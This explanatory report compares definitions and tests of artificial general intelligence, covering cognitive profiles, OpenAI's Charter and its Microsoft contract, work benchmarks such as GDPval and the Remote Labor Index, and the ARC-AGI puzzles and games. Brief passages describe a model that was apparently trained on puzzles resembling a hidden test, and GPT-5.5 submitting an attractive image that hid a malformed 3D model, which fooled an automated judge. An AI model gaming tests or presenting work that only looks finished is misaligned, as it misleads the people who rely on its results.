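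The DeepMind list differs considerably from the ten CHC domains, although both come from research on people. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three domains, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as one faculty. Speed is a full domain in the CHC list, but the DeepMind researchers measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social understanding is a faculty in the DeepMind list. In the CHC list, the test of theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes) is worth two points, and a few related skills appear in other domains. A system with very poor social understanding could therefore score above 90 on the CHC list while failing an entire faculty on the DeepMind list.

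To evaluate an AI system, researchers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because both people and machines can do unusually well or badly on a particular style of question. The researchers then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile.

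Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but such a system would still score above the median more consistently than most people.

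The two approaches also treat memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools and regard search and long context windows as ways of hiding a weakness. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind test the whole system with its tools and accept any method that keeps track of information. An AI agent that writes notes to a file each evening and reads them the next morning might pass the DeepMind test of memory but get zero for memory storage on Hendrycks's list, if the grader counted the file as an external tool. The DeepMind rule is more useful for predicting what the agent can do at work, while the stricter rule is better for finding out whether the model itself can learn from experience.

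The DeepMind framework still lacked many of the tests it needed, so Google launched a contest on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants would have from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, which they could try out on leading models. The prizes totalled 200,000 dollars, with 10,000 dollars for each of the two best entries in every category and 25,000 dollars for each of the four best overall.

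Google promised the results for 1 June, but it remains unclear who won and whether the contest filled the gaps. A machine-written news summary from July, *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), gives too little detail to settle either question. It reports that an AI model won one of the larger prizes and that some participants doubted the quality of the winning entry, but it does not identify the model or explain how it could win a contest for designing tests.

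None of these sources gives a score for a model released in 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati analysed four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten domains. The DeepMind profiles describe imaginary systems. The 57 per cent is therefore a 2025 model's score and may not reflect the current state of AI. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, mainly because of problems such as false answers and the lack of continual learning. Checking that forecast would require testing a current model on the same tasks.

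### Whether machine abilities cluster as human ones do

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Because of this pattern, a fairly short IQ test can give some indication of a person's general abilities. IQ tests also combine subtest results into a total, so strengths can offset weaknesses, as they do in the AGI score. This is less of a problem with people because few people excel in one broad ability and have almost none of another. GPT-5 does have that kind of profile, so a total describes it much less well.

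There is some evidence that machine abilities cluster too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI models are highly correlated with the amount of computation used in their initial training, so models trained with more computation are generally better at many things. But these correlations compare models with each other and do not show that any single model is balanced. Scores in ten domains could all rise together while some stayed far below others. An ability that every model lacks would not appear in the correlations, because the models would not differ in it.

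Human abilities also depend on each other in ways that machine abilities may not. Fourati argues from this dependence, citing research in which limits on working memory and processing speed constrained children's reasoning. The argument may not carry over to machines such as GPT-5. A person who had never been able to store a new memory could not have learned calculus, but GPT-5 learned mathematics during training, which ended before anyone used it. It therefore scores full marks in mathematics and zero for storing anything new. The closest human comparison is an adult who develops amnesia after finishing school, and psychologists did not design IQ tests around such cases.

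For this reason, a test that is valid for people may not be valid for machines. When a student gets the top grade in physics, an employer can reasonably assume that the student could also learn chemistry, remember instructions and notice an obvious mistake. We can infer much less from the same grade for a language model, because we do not know which other abilities go with it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for Raven's puzzles, which they use to measure abstract reasoning but not a machine's overall intelligence. Machines therefore need more testing than people, since testers must directly check many abilities they could assume in a human.

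A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, instead of seeing each letter as people do. Burnell and colleagues mention the well-known difficulty models had counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A child who could not do this would probably have trouble reading, but a model that fails may still understand a long novel. The DeepMind researchers think it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to machines and that machines will develop abilities missing from any list based on people, so they see their ten faculties as a starting point.

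*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) objects more broadly to human standards, arguing that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. Human abilities also suit a particular range of tasks, so even a perfect copy of human performance would not be general in any absolute sense. In Majumdar's view, a claim that a system is an AGI is meaningful only if it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources the system may use.

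One of the AGI score's example questions requires the system to supply the next word of the song "White Christmas", which a well-educated adult in Jakarta might not know. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. But a detailed scoring procedure largely meets Majumdar's demand, because it defines which tasks count and what a pass requires. The DeepMind protocol also specifies which people to test and under what conditions. By Majumdar's standard, it makes sense to say that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 points on this list, but not that it has 57 per cent of human intelligence, because a different but equally reasonable list would give a different figure.

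## Outperforming people at most paid work

A definition of AGI can take its tasks from the labour market instead of from psychology, since wages already show which abilities people value enough to pay for. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). A machine passes this test by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, so researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson favoured general-purpose systems over a separate program for each job. People could teach such a system to do any of thousands of jobs, much as they train a new employee.

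OpenAI's 2018 Charter used a similar standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. The Charter's definition is easier to test, but each phrase leaves something undefined.

### The Charter's definition, phrase by phrase

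"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to set up every task and check every result. If a law firm's software drafted all its contracts while a lawyer explained what each client wanted and corrected the drafts, few people would call the software highly autonomous. The Charter sets no limit on how much supervision a system may need.

"Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a system that only equals people does not pass. It is unclear whether cost and speed count. A translation program could take most of the work from professionals by being a thousand times cheaper, even if its translations were slightly worse. It is also unclear which humans a system must outperform. Morris and colleagues matched the Charter to their Virtuoso level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but a system that did better than the typical worker in each job would arguably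 pass too.

The Charter makes no exception for physical work, so "economically valuable work" includes plumbing, nursing and cleaning. It arguably also includes unpaid work that has an obvious market price, such as looking after one's own children. The range of valuable work also changes over time. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls and people move to other jobs. A system might outperform people at most of the work they did in 2018 but not at most of the work in a later economy, because employers would then be paying people mainly for what machines could not do.

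"Most" is the hardest word to interpret, because the Charter doesn't specify what to count. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in five occupations. Everyone works the same hours and divides them equally among ten tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay in dollars | Tasks, out of ten, that the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 5 | 100 | 8 |
| Programmer | 10 | 100 | 9 |
| Accountant | 10 | 50 | 8 |
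| Care worker | 35 | 20 | 2 |
| Cleaner | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The AI does 27 of the 50 tasks better than people, or 54 per cent, so it passes if "most" refers to tasks. Those tasks take up only 28 per cent of working hours, because three-quarters of the workers are cleaners and care workers. The same tasks account for 56 per cent of wages, because lawyers and programmers earn much more. If we count occupations, the AI is better at most of the tasks in three out of five, but it cannot completely take over any of them. (Surveys that ask when AI will automate all tasks or all occupations face the same ambiguity.) Leaving out the two physical jobs raises the AI's share of working hours from 28 to 84 per cent.

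Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights jobs by wages. As Fletcher and Khan describe his "Economic Turing Test", an AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it on the strength of its work without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted this way. The test requires an AI to do a whole job, so the system in the table might not pass for any job, even though it does tasks worth 56 per cent of all wages.

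### A definition with legal force

For almost seven years, OpenAI's largest commercial partnership depended on when AGI arrived. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so the two companies needed a way to tell when that happened. The only public definition was the sentence in the Charter.

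Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been achieved, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025). After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about 100 billion dollars. The companies had not disclosed this agreement, and it's unclear how the criterion fitted with the board's authority. The Information presented the profits as a requirement for AGI, whereas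 Ticong describes reaching them as a separate way for Microsoft to lose access.

The figure came from a limit on what investors could earn, so it has no connection with any particular mental ability. It is also hard to apply. Fletcher and Khan ask what it means for an AI to "generate" a profit, and whether the AI itself must create new economic value. If ordinary sales are enough, AI will eventually reach the threshold, and they suggest, based on revenue from Microsoft's Copilot products, that this might take about ten years. A product that earned 10 billion dollars a year would become AGI in its tenth year even if it never improved. A system that could do every job, however, might never qualify if competition kept its price close to its running cost.

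The two companies also had opposite interests, because a declaration of AGI would give OpenAI more freedom and take rights away from Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do, even when the technology has not changed.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts, instead of OpenAI's board, would make the final decision on whether AGI had been reached. Much less now depended on that decision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end with AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI by itself.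 The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the standard they would apply.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. On 27 April, they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge came to the same conclusion.

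The day before, OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of the company's principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves out the Charter's explanation of the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more political and more focused on the present than the Charter.

The contract is strong evidence that the Charter's definition was too vague to enforce. Both companies had billions of dollars at stake and so had good reason to find a workable test. They tried a board's judgement, a profit figure and a panel of experts before settling on calendar dates.

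### Two tests of paid work

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving AI systems real work and asking people in the trade to judge the results. OpenAI's own test of this kind, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 digital occupations that together earn 3 trillion dollars a year. These were the digital occupations with the highest total wages within each of nine sectors, every one of which contributes more than 5 per cent of American GDP. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60 per cent of its tasks as digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency.

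Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a medical equipment manufacturer's price quotation, and another is to write a private investigator's report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They could choose either one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

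Scores rose quickly over the next few months. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, with wins on 60 per cent of tasks and ties on 14 per cent, according to a review of the test by the research organisation Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71 per cent, but 21 points of that came from ties. If "outperform" means doing better, this version outperformed the professionals on exactly half of the tasks, not on most of them.

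*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower estimate. It tests AI systems on 240 projects, such as product designs, architectural plans and animated videos, most of which freelancers had done for real clients on the platform Upwork. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost 633 dollars. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and it succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. At the launch in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

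The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher results for newer models: 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the Center also improved the harness. Each system now gets up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticises the work and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of 150 dollars per project, three times that of the other two models, because it costs more to run. When people did the projects, the median cost was 200 dollars.

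The index also shows how much depends on whether "most" refers to the number of projects or their dollar value. The median project cost 200 dollars, so an AI that completed the cheaper half would earn at most about a sixth of the roughly 144,000-dollar total. Mazeika and colleagues track both dollars earned and projects completed, but their headline figures count projects.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

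In February 2026, the best score was 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. A single model, GPT-5.2, scored above 70 per cent on GDPval at its strongest settings, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5 per cent on a medium setting.

The main reason is probably the kind of work involved. Most GDPval tasks require research and writing, and the results are usually text or office documents. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, because its designers needed projects that evaluators could inspect in a web browser. Language models are much better at text than at 3D models and video. Even within the index, according to Scale Labs, the early successes included report writing and data retrieval, along with some audio and image work. Nearly half of the failures were due to poor quality, including drawings and models that looked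 as if a child had made them.

Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the projects, which take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety later found that the models were no less successful on projects that had taken freelancers longer, which weakens this explanation. Current models can finish hours of coding in minutes but can't do some work that can be quick for a professional, such as transcribing a piece of music. Brand and Burnham's review also includes a third test, APEX-Agents, with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert only about two hours. The top score was 30 per cent, well below GDPval's, although the test's designers intended the tasks to be difficult for AI and hid the useful files among irrelevant ones.

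The software around the models also affected their scores. Brand and Burnham think the first Remote Labor Index results understated what models could do, because each system had only an hour and lacked many of the programs a designer would use. Patwardhan and colleagues found that better instructions and a few technical changes raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by five percentage points. A low score may therefore reflect a poor set-up, but the Center's later results suggest that this was part of the problem and not most of it. With far more time and better software, the best model still failed on five projects out of six.

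Both tests depend on human judgement. On GDPval, two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so taste must affect the scores. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

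Replacing the human judges with AI creates a worse problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current AI systems are not good at using 3D software.

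Many of the newest results come from GDPval-AA, which uses tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of paid work, but does not measure models against people. As Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI judge compared models' work only with that of other models. The results are Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and show who is likely to beat whom. On the second version of the test, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI to suggest that AGI had arrived, but Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported in September that it was about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the older model's work about 56 times in 100. Astra took far fewer steps per task, so it may have been less thorough rather than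 less able.

None of these scores shows what share of all paid work AI can do. OpenAI's researchers had wage data for 831 occupations and chose 44, all mostly digital. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out any project that requires talking to the client. In both tests, the system gets one complete set of instructions and produces one result. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs people often have to work out what the task is, and found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context. A model could therefore get a perfect score on either test without being "highly autonomous". Brand and Burnham expect that systems with high scores would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

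On this evidence, no system has met the Charter's definition. The best models can match or beat professionals on most of the well-specified desk tasks in GDPval, but Fable 5 failed on more than 80 per cent of the freelance projects. Including physical work would further lower the share of work at which AI matches or beats people.

### Profitable products that are not general

Earning money is a poor sign of general ability because narrow products can be extremely profitable. Fletcher and Khan point out that Google's search engine has been better than any individual at recalling facts for at least a decade, and that Excel instantly solves financial equations that no person could. Nobody calls either AGI. A threshold of 100 billion dollars in profit would count a successful search engine as AGI. Building a valuable company, a criterion associated with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is a similarly weak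 test because one good product can make a company valuable.

The Charter's definition is less vulnerable, because no single product does most of the work in an economy. But it refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand narrow programs, each superb at one occupation, might satisfy it together. Something similar has happened in farming, which once employed most people. Machines with no general intelligence now do much of that work better than people did.

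Defenders of economic definitions can reply that work is what the public cares about. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think. An accountant who loses her job to a program is no better off if the program can only do accounting. The reply is convincing for anyone planning for unemployment or lost tax revenue, and the share of paid work that machines can do is worth measuring whether or not we call the result AGI.

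This definition is less convincing as an account of general intelligence, because a thousand narrow programs would satisfy it just as well as one system that can do a thousand jobs. If a new occupation appeared, engineers would have to build another narrow program for it, whereas the kind of system Nilsson wanted could learn the job.

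## Learning unfamiliar tasks

Some researchers define intelligence as the ability to cope with tasks one hasn't prepared for. They would see good evidence of this ability in a novice who learns a job in a week, but none in a program that already does the job perfectly. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a formula. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a rival definition in 2019, along with a set of puzzles to test it. OpenAI cited results on a later version of those puzzles as one of its main reasons for suggesting in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

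### Reward across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that most describe an individual pursuing goals in an environment it does not fully know. They condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They pointed out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the computer Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

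To make the sentence precise, they describe every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that is higher when things are going well. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, but an intelligent agent would notice after enough rounds if the coins were biased, and would change its guess. The agent's score over all environments is:

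Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
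- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. A specialist masters the simplest environment but scores zero in the other two, while a generalist does moderately well in all three.

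| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.5** | **0.525** |

The generalist scores slightly higher. Succeeding in more environments raises the score, but simple environments carry the most weight, so an agent that mastered B and C but failed at A would score only 0.375.

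The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, an intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection matters for AGI because the tasks people care about may not have short descriptions.

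Nobody can calculate a real system's universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Researchers can only approximate K, the length of that description. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

The ranking also depends on the reference machine, which is like a choice of programming language. Suppose environment B takes three bits to describe on a different machine. Its weight falls to 1/8 and the generalist's score drops to 0.45, so the specialist, still at 0.5, now ranks as more intelligent. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long text. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the bits are in an exponent, so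 ten extra bits divide a weight by about a thousand.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much scores can depend on the weights. They imagine an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and any other brings nothing, and they give this environment almost all of the total weight. With suitable choices, an agent that does nothing can get nearly the highest possible score. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be the best under one set of weights, can get nearly the lowest under another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural machine, and an earlier attempt to find such a test had failed.

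The formula is therefore more useful for describing what "general" might mean than for grading machines. It also does not measure how an agent acquired its ability. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can do well just by storing the actions AIXI would take up to some fixed step and looking them up.

### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a given task, either by building their own knowledge into it or by training it on enough examples. For example, a program could record millions of situations from a video game with the right move for each, then copy the move from whichever recorded situation is closest to the current one. With enough recordings it could master the game, but it would be no better prepared for a different one.

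Chollet gives the example of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks. A fair measure must account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the test differs from that experience. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Chollet also separates the learner from what it produces. In his view, an engineer who writes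 a program to solve one IQ puzzle has shown intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

Under this definition, a test's tasks must be new to the system's developers as well as to the system, or the developers can supply the answers themselves. The test should also require only knowledge that people and machines can share. Chollet's list of this knowledge excludes language and learned symbols. He takes it from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, humans are born with a basic grasp of small numbers and geometry, and they assume from birth that objects persist and move as wholes and that some things act on goals.

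Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the range of tasks a measure of intelligence should cover. They wanted a single scale for every possible agent, while he thinks a measure has to start from a definite range of tasks. He also thinks human tasks are the only range we can currently use. He presents his definition as useful but does not claim it is the only valid one.

### Two generations of grid puzzles

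Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, were later renamed ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grids might contain several scattered shapes, and the second grids only the largest shape, recoloured red. Most people would see what to do after two or three pairs, even if they had never seen the rule before.

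The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, finds little improvement before 2024. Larger language models didn't help much, because they mostly retrieved and blended patterns from their training text. The best competition entries of 2024 solved a little over half of the puzzles by training further on each puzzle's own examples during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first commercial models to make real progress.

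The foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so that people needed about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. More than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles to ensure that all were solvable. The top entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

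Both tests eventually had the problem Chollet had described. The foundation kept the official puzzles private, but they resembled the published ones. A developer could ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its best clue is that Google's Gemini 3, when given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred to green and magenta in its reasoning. Those were the correct ARC colours for the numbers, though the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

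### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a kind of maze, and later levels add guards and then moving patrols. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

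The score depends on the number of actions a system takes on its first attempt. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the middle person as the baseline. A system's score for the level is then:

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops an unusually short solution from making up for failures elsewhere. Because the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken is squared, trial and error lowers the score sharply. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries had mostly tried as many actions as possible in the hope of winning by chance.

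Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles, because it shows how much experience a system needed within the game. It does not show how much experience the system had beforehand. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would need fewer actions without being a better learner in Chollet's sense. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also points out that this rule does not penalize thinking, so a system can reason for any length of time before each move.

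The foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games because a game qualified only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. A typical person would not get a perfect score. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, and the private games are harder.

AI systems began far below that. The table gives scores on private games in ARC Prize's own minimal set-up, where models have no outside tools.

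| Date | Model | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| by July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| by September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |

### Astra's two scores

At the launch in March, the foundation refused to count results that depended on a special harness, because it had seen that they could be misleading. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another game. People had built their own understanding of some games into the software, and that understanding did not carry over to others.

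OpenAI raised a different complaint in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the official set-up that hurt OpenAI's models. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and produced about a sixth as much text.

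Unlike the Duke harness, these two settings contain no advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The foundation had predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models.

When Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran 55 private games at six settings for how much the model reasons:

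| Reasoning setting | Standard score, per cent | Provider Adapter score, per cent | Standard cost, thousand dollars | Provider Adapter cost, thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The well-known 99.9 per cent is the best of six similar results. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a great deal with the Standard harness. Even so, with the Standard harness Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

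Many reports compare Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The comparable scores are 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large gain in a few months.

Other companies have reported similar jumps without a new model. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent to completing every level with a harness from Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95 per cent for the same model with its own harness. These claims need independent checks on private games, because the foundation has published a harness that gets 100 per cent on the public ones by replaying human moves.

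Astra's score with the Standard harness is better for comparing it with other companies' models, but its score with the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing it with people. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, since it supplies all the necessary information and the model only has to decide what to write down.

 

Human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next, and none of ARC Prize's testers had to play without that memory. Even the lower score may be above the average person's, since OpenAI estimates that the average person scores 48 per cent on easier games.

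With the Provider Adapter at its max setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for tu93, including a maze solver and a model of the patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

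Astra was less efficient with money. The 99.9 per cent run cost about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The foundation had considered measuring efficiency by data, time, computing and risk, but chose to count only actions.

### What a perfect score leaves open

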